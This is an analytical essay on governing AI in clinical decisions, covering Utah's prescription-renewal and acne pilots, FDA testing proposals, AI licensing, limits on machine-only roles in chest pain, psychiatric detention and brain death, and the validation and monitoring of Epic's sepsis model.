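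News reports have described the pilot as more automated than it was. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* said in January that the AI renewed prescriptions "without physician involvement", then explained that doctors were checking the first 250 in each class of medicine. The agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total, which is far fewer, because its list of about 190 medicines covers at least nine classes. If each patient had one renewal, physicians would check an average of little more than one per medicine, so they might see hardly any renewals of the riskier medicines before review moved to the second stage.

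The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit after about three months. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system had found weaknesses. After five months, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

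Out of 100 requests, then, the system would have renewed six or seven that a physician wanted to look into further. Those renewals would not necessarily have been errors. Doctronic's own analyses rated the risk from earlier disagreements as minor to moderate at most, and *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's presentation to the board, says that reviewers agree with the system as often as with each other. But the physicians judged each case from information the system had collected, so their agreement cannot show whether it asked the right questions. A better test would have a second clinician interview some of the patients without seeing the system's notes.

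Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also addresses missing information. A patient's medical record might show that her kidneys have begun to fail since she collected her blood pressure tablets, whereas Surescripts shows only that she collected them. The office nevertheless recommended encouraging patients to share their records instead of requiring it. It noted that, by one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and that pharmacists and online doctors already renew medicines without full records. The memorandum concedes that the comparison with pharmacists and online doctors is imperfect, since past results matter most in long-term illness. It also says that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it proposes a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, which is on the list.

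The memorandum proposes firmer limits on specific medicines. It would remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and have the system ask about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners and send any worrying answer to a physician. It would also delete a clause in Doctronic's terms saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". These corrections are useful, but the state proposed them four months after the launch, and the licensing board could have raised at least the questions about flecainide and blood thinners beforehand.

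### First prescriptions for acne

A second pilot lets software choose a patient's first treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health began offering the service on 5 October 2026 for one year, with a possible two-year extension. Adults scan their faces with an app and answer questions about their health. The software scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot excludes severe acne, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems, and that Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

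The table compares the planned reviews. The last row uses a standard approximation: if reviewers find no serious errors in *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician checks every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
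| Physician checks a sample | 5% to 10% each month | At least 10% each month |
| Serious-error rate still possible after a perfect first stage | 1.2% | 3% |

A 3% rate of serious errors would be alarming for most medicines. Serious errors are less likely with acne creams, because their side effects are usually redness, dryness and peeling. The first stage is long enough to find common mistakes, such as often overlooking patients' allergies, but not rare ones.

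Reports of this pilot also differ on the human role. The headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients and prescribe* (2026) describes prescriptions without direct human oversight, but the article lists the physicians' reviews. *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, from the local radio station KDXU, describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third, while HealthDay gives the intervals as weekly and monthly. All the reports say that a physician approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions, so the software did not yet have a machine-only role at launch.

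Each prescription still carries a clinician's name, even when no clinician wrote it. In the Doctronic pilot, the state agreed not to discipline clinicians just for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI authorized. A patient who sees a doctor's name on the bottle would assume the doctor had considered her case, so the label should identify who or what made the decision.

The state handled the licensing board better this time. Nolla met with the board before the launch, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. But the published evidence is thin. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports the company's claim that its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of internal tests.

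### Adjusting treatment within a physician's limits

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a system that talks to patients and adjusts their care within limits set by a physician. According to Innolitics, a language model conducts the conversation, while a fixed, rule-based protocol determines what changes. The physician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment.

Nayak and colleagues (2023) tested a similar arrangement in a trial of 32 adults with type 2 diabetes. A voice assistant asked one group about their blood sugar and adjusted their insulin by a prescribed protocol. The median time to reach the right dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days with usual care.

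This design makes a conversational system much easier to judge. The system might misunderstand a blood sugar reading, but it cannot invent a treatment, and testers can check the rules separately from the conversation. The physician's limits also protect patients without her having to watch each exchange, but they don't protect a patient whose diagnosis was wrong from the start or who develops a new illness that the protocol never asks about. Nolla, which chooses from eight medicines, shares part of this design, but the software also decides whether the patient has acne that it may treat.

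### The FDA's competency assessment

A manufacturer cannot test a conversational system on every question a patient might ask. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which introduced the two-axis framework, therefore borrows from how medicine assesses physicians. Testing would begin with benchmarking, a large set of tests without real patients, followed by clinical confirmation. Testers would examine the finished product, because the same language model can behave differently with other instructions or safeguards.

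According to Innolitics, the paper proposes ten areas for benchmarking. Several address the difficulties of conversation directly:

- Recognizing emergencies: how many exchanges the system needs before it sends someone to urgent care, and whether it sends too many or too few.
- Gathering information: whether it asks follow-up questions and considers enough possible diagnoses, or settles on one too soon.
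- Knowing its limits: whether it expresses confidence about matters that are uncertain, and whether it defers to a clinician.
- Reliability: whether its answer survives a repeat, a rewording or a change in the order of the facts.

Clinical confirmation has five forms, listed here in order of increasing patient exposure. A company can run the system on past patients' records, run it silently alongside real care, test it with trained actors, or have clinicians judge how it handles real cases. The fifth and most demanding form is a study that follows patients forward in time, which the FDA would not require for every device.

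Actors are useful for finding the questions that a system fails to ask. If the patient's pain spreads to the back in the script and the system never asks about it, the investigators can see the omission. Clinicians who judge a transcript from a real patient have no script to compare it with, so they can overlook the same gap. But a script includes only the difficulties its writers thought of, so testing with actors cannot replace following real patients.

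Another question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells its services to small companies, strongly favours this trade, partly because studies before sale can bankrupt them. The trade suits treatments whose failures patients notice and can reverse, but it is poorly suited to systems that assess chest pain. A patient whom such a system wrongly reassures may die at home or go to another hospital, and the manufacturer may never hear of it.

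### Licensing an AI as a clinician

Some proposals take the comparison with physicians further and would license the system. The FDA paper cites a framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, published in *JAMA* in 2026. Utah's presentation to its licensing board lists physician licensure as one of four long-term options. Under that option, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce standards from then on. According to The Insider's summary of an Associated Press report, legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states are drafting bills to license medical AI. Many of the bills use a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank established by a co-founder of the software company Palantir.

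A licence would let software practise lawfully under state rules written for people, and could define its scope of practice, as it does for nurses. A residency would also require the system to do easier work under supervision before taking on harder work. Utah's three stages already resemble a short residency.

The exam is the weak part of the analogy. A medical licensing exam tests a small sample of what a doctor needs to know, which works because human abilities tend to be correlated. A candidate who can manage a complicated case of heart failure will almost certainly recognize that a patient who has stopped breathing needs help. She has also spent years treating patients under supervision. A model may answer a hard question but fail an easier one because the patient phrased it oddly. The exam questions may also have been in its training data, which the FDA lists as a problem with public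 benchmarks.

Even an average score on new questions can mislead, because it doesn't show whether a system's errors are random or repeated. In an invented example, two systems each handle 98% of 1,000 chest-pain cases correctly when each case is run once. The first has a 2% chance of error on any case, which varies from run to run. The second always gets the same 20 cases wrong, all of them older women whose main symptom is tiredness. Running each case three times and taking the majority answer would cut the first system's errors from 20 to about one. The second would still make 20 errors, and in use it would mishandle every such patient.

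The same example shows how testing a model could be better than testing a person. A model could take 100,000 cases and answer each one 50 times without remembering it, which no human candidate could do. An exam designed around the ways models fail could vary the patient's age, the wording and the order of symptoms while keeping the disease the same. The results would apply to every copy of the system, whereas each new doctor needs her own exam.

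They would apply only until the system changed. A language-model company can update the model underneath a medical product overnight, possibly without the manufacturer asking, whereas a doctor's knowledge does not change that quickly. The FDA suggests repeating the benchmarks after a change. A licence should therefore name a version and lapse when that version is replaced, unless the new one passes the same tests. Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of a related problem, which TechTarget calls scope creep, where a company makes significant changes after approval that get less scrutiny than the original product.

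The company would have to bear any penalty for mistakes, since nobody can discipline a program. If licensing bills made the software the responsible "practitioner" and so shielded the company, patients would be worse off than under ordinary device rules.

### Acne and undiagnosed chest pain

Both the acne app and a chest-pain system would question a patient, reach a diagnosis and decide what happens next. The table applies the earlier tests to each, assuming no physician sees the case first. The entries are judgements, and those for acne assume the restrictions in Utah's pilot.

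| Question | Mild-to-moderate acne | Undiagnosed chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| What does a wrong result cause? | Irritated skin, or weeks of treating another rash as acne | Possibly death, if the system reassures someone having a heart attack |
| Can anyone undo it? | Usually, by stopping the cream | Often not |
| How many diagnoses must it consider? | A fairly short list, mostly visible on the skin | A long list, including several that can kill within hours |
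| Does the system have the evidence it needs? | Mostly, from photographs and a questionnaire | Not without a heart tracing, blood tests and often an examination |
| Who would notice a mistake? | The patient, if her skin fails to improve | Perhaps nobody until she collapses |
| Could a physician check the result? | Yes, from the photographs | Only by seeing the patient or ordering tests |
| What care would she get otherwise? | Often none, or a long wait | Emergency care the same day, in most places |
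| What is she owed? | Notice that software decided, and a way to reach a clinician | The same, and quick access to someone who can act |

The two cases are alike mainly on the last question, because the duty to be honest does not depend on how dangerous the disease is. Both also raise the legal problem of who may prescribe and who is responsible for a mistake. They differ in nearly every other way, although both might use the same language model.

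The care patients would otherwise receive matters especially for acne. KDXU reports Nolla's estimate that only about 10% of Utah residents with active acne ever see a dermatologist, and that those who do wait 61 days on average. The company has an interest in these figures, but if they are roughly right, most of its patients would otherwise have had no prescription. By contrast, someone with chest pain who trusts a chatbot may miss being tested in an emergency department that evening.

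The evidence needed differs just as sharply. Suppose a health system would let software send chest-pain patients home only if it missed fewer than one heart attack in 200. By the same 3/*n* approximation, the software would have to catch 600 heart attacks in a row. If 5% of patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, the study would have to follow about 12,000 patients, and more if the software missed even one heart attack. Physicians would have to examine every patient during the study. Rarer causes of sudden death would need even larger studies.

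A system could help with chest pain sooner if it were allowed to tell a patient to call an ambulance without waiting for a physician, but never to tell her that she may safely stay at home. A false alarm would take up her evening and add to the queue at the emergency department. Investigators could measure that harm quickly, because every patient who came in would be examined. Cases in which the system gives no warning would need as much care as its advice, because a patient who has described her pain may take the lack of a warning as reassurance.

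## Writing the limit and knowing when to change it

One example of a domain limit is a rule that lets software tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, but never to stay at home. A health system that adopts such a limit should write it precisely enough that a hospital can tell whether a new product breaks it and a developer can tell what evidence would justify removing it. The table shows a possible form, filled in for one provisional and one categorical limit.

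| Part of the limit | Reassuring patients with chest pain | Detaining psychiatric patients |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Deciding that chest pain needs no examination that day | Finding that a mental disorder justifies detention |
| Patients | Adults with new chest pain whom no clinician has examined | Anyone facing compulsory admission |
| Setting | Apps, telephone lines and emergency waiting rooms | Everywhere |
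| Consequence | The patient stays at home or leaves; advice to call an ambulance is exempt | The patient loses her liberty; software may still summarize her records |
| Reason | A missed heart attack can kill before anyone notices the error | She must be able to argue her case to someone who can change the decision |
| Evidence that would lift it | No misses among 600 heart attacks, in a study where physicians examine every patient | None about accuracy |
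| Who decides | The national regulator, every two years | The legislature |

Evidence for changing a limit has to address the reason for the limit. If the reason is that missed heart attacks kill, a survey showing that patients are satisfied is irrelevant, and so is a study in which physicians agree with the software after reading the same transcript. If people justify a limit only by the software's inaccuracy but don't specify what evidence would lift it, the limit is in effect permanent, even though nobody has argued that it should be.

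A provisional limit also has to allow someone to collect the evidence that would end it. A rule could never lapse if it stopped hospitals from even running the software silently, without using its output in care, or if it required a study nobody would pay for. The chest-pain study needs about 12,000 patients, so the regulator may have to organize it across several hospitals.

Developers gain from lifting a limit and physicians who earn their living from the task gain from keeping it, so both should give evidence but neither should decide. Whoever writes the limit should specify what happens if the review date passes without a decision. A limit on chest-pain software should stay in force, because lifting it wrongly could kill people. A limit on software that prescribes acne creams could reasonably lapse, since its main effect may be to make patients wait.

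### The diagnosis of unexplained symptoms

Toma and Yusupov would keep the diagnosis of individual patients with clinicians, partly because they estimate that covering all of diagnosis would take 50,000 to 150,000 programs. The products that regulators have cleared cover less than 1% of that. The estimate assumes that each program recognizes one condition, and multiplies the number of conditions by the subtypes, stages, patient groups and kinds of equipment that might need separate programs. But a single conversational model can consider many diseases, as Microsoft's did with 304 published cases. The estimate is therefore a good argument only against building a general diagnostician from narrow programs.

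Their stronger point is that models are least reliable for rare diseases, which patients with unexplained symptoms may well have. This reason is provisional because it concerns performance, and a study of such patients could overturn it.

Experts have disagreed more about diagnosis than about other tasks. Bienefeld and colleagues asked 19 data scientists whether AI should have any part in diagnostic decisions in intensive care, and 53% said yes while 47% said no. On each of the other five tasks in the survey, at least 92% gave the same answer. The survey appeared in 2024, before most of the evidence on conversational systems, so its opinions about what AI can do may be out of date.

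Toma and Yusupov also fear that if software takes the easy cases, clinicians will be left with only the hardest ones and will lose their skill. That would count against machine-only roles even where the software performs well. A hospital could reduce this risk by giving every physician a regular share of routine cases.

### Psychiatric findings that justify detention

English law has been unusually strict in reserving this role for doctors. The Mental Health Act 1983 required doctors to have "personally examined" a patient before recommending detention, and during the COVID-19 pandemic an NHS trust in Devon asked a court whether a video call was enough. The court held that the doctors had to be physically present. NHS England's *Court's ruling on remote MHA assessments* (2021) told hospitals to stop remote assessments for detention and to reassess anyone they were holding on the basis of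 one. A model could not satisfy the act either, since even a psychiatrist on a video call did not. But the judges interpreted the act's wording without deciding whether the rule was wise, and The BMJ reports that they left any change to Parliament.

*Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, a plan for a review of research on predicting violence, suggests that machine learning could use far more of a patient's record than current methods do and might predict more accurately. Better predictions could spare people from being locked up by mistake, which is one reason to give software a larger role.

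Detention depends on more than a prediction. Suppose a model correctly warns that a man is likely to harm himself if he goes home alone. He replies that his sister will stay with him, and a psychiatrist who believes him may let him go. Detaining him would have been wrong even though the prediction was right, so he needs someone who can hear his answer and act on it.

As with opioid scores, a model's rating can also lead clinicians to disbelieve a patient. In *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) call this "machine-credentialed disbelief". In one of their examples, a patient reports worsening suicidal thoughts, but staff discount her report because the software has rated her risk as low.

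The person who decides need not be a physician. According to *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions*, American law requires "clear and convincing evidence" for commitment, and a patient whom a hospital wants to keep after the initial emergency hold usually gets a hearing within five to seven days. A judge can listen, give reasons and order a release. A human must therefore always make the decision, but the requirement for a medical opinion rests on competence and is provisional.

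*Mind, machine, and the law* describes a more radical position. Under the United Nations disability convention, a disability can never justify taking away someone's liberty, so psychiatric detention would be unacceptable even if a human made the decision. Other human rights treaties permit such detention under certain conditions. The limit in the table is a minimum for countries that allow it.

A clinician can also make the final decision without exercising independent judgment. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively because they feared legal liability. Such a psychiatrist might detain everyone the model flags. Madeira and colleagues want clinicians to record why they followed or overrode the software in decisions about compulsory care. A written limit should require this, because otherwise a clinician could satisfy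 the limit with only a signature.

### Death and the withdrawal of life support

In England, trained nurses as well as physicians can verify an expected death. The rules are stricter when a ventilator keeps a patient's heart beating after the brain has stopped working. The code of practice of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, which represents Britain's medical specialties, requires two experienced doctors to do the tests together and then repeat them. They must first rule out drugs, low body temperature and other conditions that can mimic brain death.

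This limit exists mainly because a mistake would be final and almost impossible to discover, since treatment stops and the patient then dies whether or not the finding was correct. Evidence could remove this reason, but it would be very hard to obtain because investigators would have no better standard for judging the software than the doctors' tests. Lifting the limit would also bring little benefit, because a patient on a ventilator already has doctors nearby.

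Part of the question is not medical. New Jersey, for example, does not allow doctors to declare someone dead on the basis of brain function if that would violate the person's religious beliefs. Only lawmakers can choose such a rule, although software could apply it.

A prediction used to decide whether to withdraw life support can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose 100 unconscious patients have the same test results. Doctors withdraw life support from 80, who all die, and continue treating the other 20, of whom four recover. A model trained on these records would estimate that 96% of such patients die. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, about 20 of the 100 would have recovered if doctors had continued treating them all. The model would still appear highly accurate in any hospital where doctors made the same decisions.

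The effect may be large in practice. Elmer and colleagues (2016) studied North American patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. Doctors had withdrawn life support from some of them within 72 hours because the outlook for the brain seemed poor. The researchers estimated that, with continued treatment, 26% of this group would have survived and 16% would have recovered well enough to function. These are statistical estimates, since nobody can observe what would have happened to those patients.

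A limit on machine prognosis in this role should therefore lapse only on evidence from patients whose treatment continued, for example in places where doctors rarely withdraw it. That limit is provisional, but the decision to withdraw treatment also depends on whether the patient would have wanted to live with severe disability, which even a perfect forecast can't settle. Someone has to discuss that with the people who knew her, and the reason for reserving that conversation for a person holds however accurate the forecasts become.

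### Diagnoses that lead to irreversible treatment

About 90% of the data scientists whom Bienefeld and colleagues surveyed thought that AI would always need a human in the lead when prescribing in intensive care. One respondent argued that a professional should approve every prescription because mistakes are so serious. But another compared medical AI to self-driving cars and expected people to stop supervising it gradually, starting with the uses where it performs best.

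The harm from mistaken diagnoses is a provisional reason for the limit, because safeguards could reduce it. For example, before surgeons act on a model's diagnosis, a hospital could require a second test that would not fail for the same reason. The earlier rule about discussing life-altering treatment with a clinician would still apply without exception, but it doesn't cover whether a model may make the diagnosis.

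Strokes show why an independent test matters. Toma and Yusupov describe an experiment in which five general-purpose models read the same head scan and one mistook a blocked artery for a bleed. The opposite mistake could lead a hospital to give a clot-dissolving drug to a patient who is bleeding. One scan cannot establish an error rate, and models built for the task may do much better. A limit on this role should also account for delay, because if a hospital has no specialist at night, a patient who waits for one may lose brain tissue that a correct machine diagnosis could have saved.

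### Whether any limit should be permanent

Opponents of permanent limits point out that most reasons for them concern errors, and error rates change. Keeping a limit after its reason no longer applies harms patients. A model that misses cases can still help when many patients never see a specialist, as in diabetic eye screening. Unnecessary referrals also matter, and the net benefit measure can account for them. But the fact that physicians outperform the model would not be enough to justify the limit.

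This argument is strongest for unexplained symptoms, because many people have no doctor to ask. It is weak for brain death and life support, which concern patients already under a doctor's care. Detention lies in between, since a shortage of psychiatrists can leave someone waiting in a police cell or an emergency department. That shortage is a reason to employ more psychiatrists or to let other trained people decide.

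Defenders of permanent limits argue that some tasks belong to people no matter what machines can do. All the data scientists in the intensive care survey said that AI should not take over interaction with patients, and the clinicians agreed. *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare* supports a similar view on the grounds that software cannot feel empathy and that the bond between therapist and patient is the best predictor of successful treatment. Only the first reason is independent of treatment results. If the bond matters because it makes treatment work, a trial could show whether patients do as well with software.

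A ban on all interaction would also be too broad. It would rule out the voice assistant that helped people with diabetes adjust their insulin, even though those patients gave up no authority over their lives by talking to it.

The better argument for a permanent limit applies to findings that give other people power over a patient. She can ignore a referral but not a detention order. More accurate software would make fewer errors, but it would not give her a hearing. The law can forbid software from ordering detention and still let it trigger an early review for anyone it flags as needlessly held in a hospital. Someone who should not be detained might prefer a correct answer from a machine to a wrong one from a psychiatrist, but this arrangement does not force that choice.

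Even a categorical limit should have a review date, because people may come to think that the reason for it was mistaken, or find another safeguard that serves the same purpose better. Better accuracy is not grounds for removing such a limit.

### The Epic sepsis model

In the intensive care survey, monitoring was the only task that most of the data scientists would have let AI do without human input. One of them saw little danger in occasional failures because "it's not that patients will die from this". But monitoring includes warning of sepsis, and one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

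The company Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on records of past patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. This study is the source of the earlier figures of two thirds of cases missed and 88% of alerts false. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 whom clinicians had not treated promptly. Because the model only alerted staff, they could still recognize the cases it missed, a protection that would be absent if the model had a machine-only role.

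Epic's own figures had been much better, partly because the company defined sepsis differently. It identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, said that the model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and discarded scores from after clinicians had acted. Singh did not think Epic's calculation was wrong, but it measured something of little use to a hospital.

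Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports how it performed at four health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reports how an untuned copy performed at three hospitals near Boston. In the table, the AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

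| Model and patients | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 | 12% |
| First version, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Second version, same four systems | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Second version, Boston area, one result per stay | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Second version, Boston area, every prediction counted | 0.62 | 4% |

The second version was better than the first at all four systems, but most of its alerts were still false. Its performance also varied between systems. To detect 60% of cases, one system had to set the cut-off at 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a cut-off that worked at one could have failed at the other.

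The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the second version is unreliable until then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model found about 42% of cases there.

The last two rows describe the same model and the same patients. Counting one result per stay gives the model credit for its highest score shortly before sepsis began. But nurses and doctors receive alerts one at a time, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals often do to spare their staff, the AUC fell to 0.53.

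The 2021 study led to a better second version, which 731 hospitals were using by August 2025, but more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first. Regulators and hospitals therefore need a way to withdraw models as well as approve them.

### Supervising a machine-only role

Before a hospital lets a model make any decisions, it should run the model on its own patients without showing clinical staff the output. Tuttle and colleagues were able to test the sepsis model this way because staff could not yet see its scores.

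A clean test is harder to get once staff see the alerts, because they may respond by ordering cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis in both 2026 studies. An alert can so help create the diagnosis that makes it look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not rule this out, though the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably at their four systems after the switch.

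The silent trial should report results by patient group. At the cut-off Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the model in Boston detected 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67% in those over 69. It also raised false alerts for about a third of the older patients without sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones. Only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis, so the 35% is a rough estimate. Results differed much less between men and women and were broadly similar across races.

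The hospital should then lock the version, cut-off and equipment it has tested, because its evidence applies only to that combination. This is difficult when the product relies on another company's language model. Covington reports that the FDA has asked how manufacturers can detect and respond to changes in such models, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A hospital's own contract should at least require notice before any change.

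A lock can also keep a bad model in use, as happened with Epic's first version, so the lock should expire. When a new version arrives, the hospital can run it silently beside the old one and compare them on the same patients.

While the model is in use, the hospital needs both quick and slow ways of finding errors. The quickest is to track the share of patients the model clears each week, which doesn't require knowing the correct diagnoses. If that share rises from 70% to 78%, something may have changed, such as the mix of patients or a scanner's settings. Having physicians re-read a random sample of the cleared cases takes longer. Checking disease registries for later diagnoses takes longer still, but it also reveals what the physicians missed.

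### How many negatives to re-read

Suppose physicians re-read *n* randomly chosen negatives and find no missed disease. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, the bound is about 3/*n*, the approximation already used for the Utah pilots, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Showing that fewer than one negative in 1,000 is wrong therefore takes about 3,000 re-readings, and more if the physicians find any misses.

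| Misses found | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Re-readings needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | About 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | About 7,800 |

The 3,000 re-readings would take 140 hours at the 2.8 minutes per patient that radiologists took in the chest X-ray experiment. The hospital should fix the sample size beforehand, because adding cases until the result looks good enough would make the bound invalid.

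One in 1,000 may also be a weaker standard than it sounds. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have breast cancer, and the model clears 70,000 of them. A miss rate of one in 1,000 negatives would mean 70 missed cancers, or 12% of the total. To show that the model misses fewer than 5% of the cancers, the programme would have to re-read about 7,000 negatives without finding a cancer.

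The calculation assumes that the physicians recognize every miss. If they recognize only three in four, finding no misses in a sample of 3,000 shows only that the miss rate is below one in 750. They may recognize fewer still if they know that the model has cleared every image in the sample, so the hospital should mix in some images with known disease.

A small group needs a larger share of the sample than it has of the negatives. If a minority makes up 5% of the negatives, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 150 of its members. Finding no misses among them rules out only a miss rate above 2%, 20 times the target. The hospital can re-read extra negatives from that group, or pool results with other hospitals that use the same version and cut-off, though pooled averages can hide a fault at one hospital.

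### When to suspend the model

The hospital should choose the threshold for suspension before it starts using the model, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad month. Suppose it tolerates one miss per 1,000 negatives and re-reads 500 of them each month. The table shows how often each of three rules would trigger a suspension in a given month, first if the model is performing as promised and then if its miss rate has risen fivefold.

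| Suspend after | Miss rate still 1 in 1,000 | Miss rate now 5 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 miss | 39% | 92% |
| 2 misses | 9% | 71% |
| 3 misses | 1.4% | 46% |

The first rule would stop a sound model several times a year, and staff would soon ignore it. The third would rarely stop a sound model but would fail to detect a serious deterioration in more than half of months. A hospital could combine the second and third rules. After two misses, physicians would investigate and re-read a larger sample, and after three, the model would stop deciding cases alone. The hospital should also suspend the model after some events regardless of the number of misses, such as an unannounced software update or a death that the model's error probably caused.

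Someone on duty must have the authority to suspend the model the same day, without asking the manufacturer. Physicians then have to take over its cases. They should also re-read the negatives it has issued since the last satisfactory sample, because some of those patients may have disease that is still treatable. A hospital that no longer has its own readers cannot do either, so it needs a standing agreement with another hospital or a reading service. A remote clinic that cannot arrange this should decide in advance whether to refer every patient or stop testing during a suspension, depending on which would do less harm.
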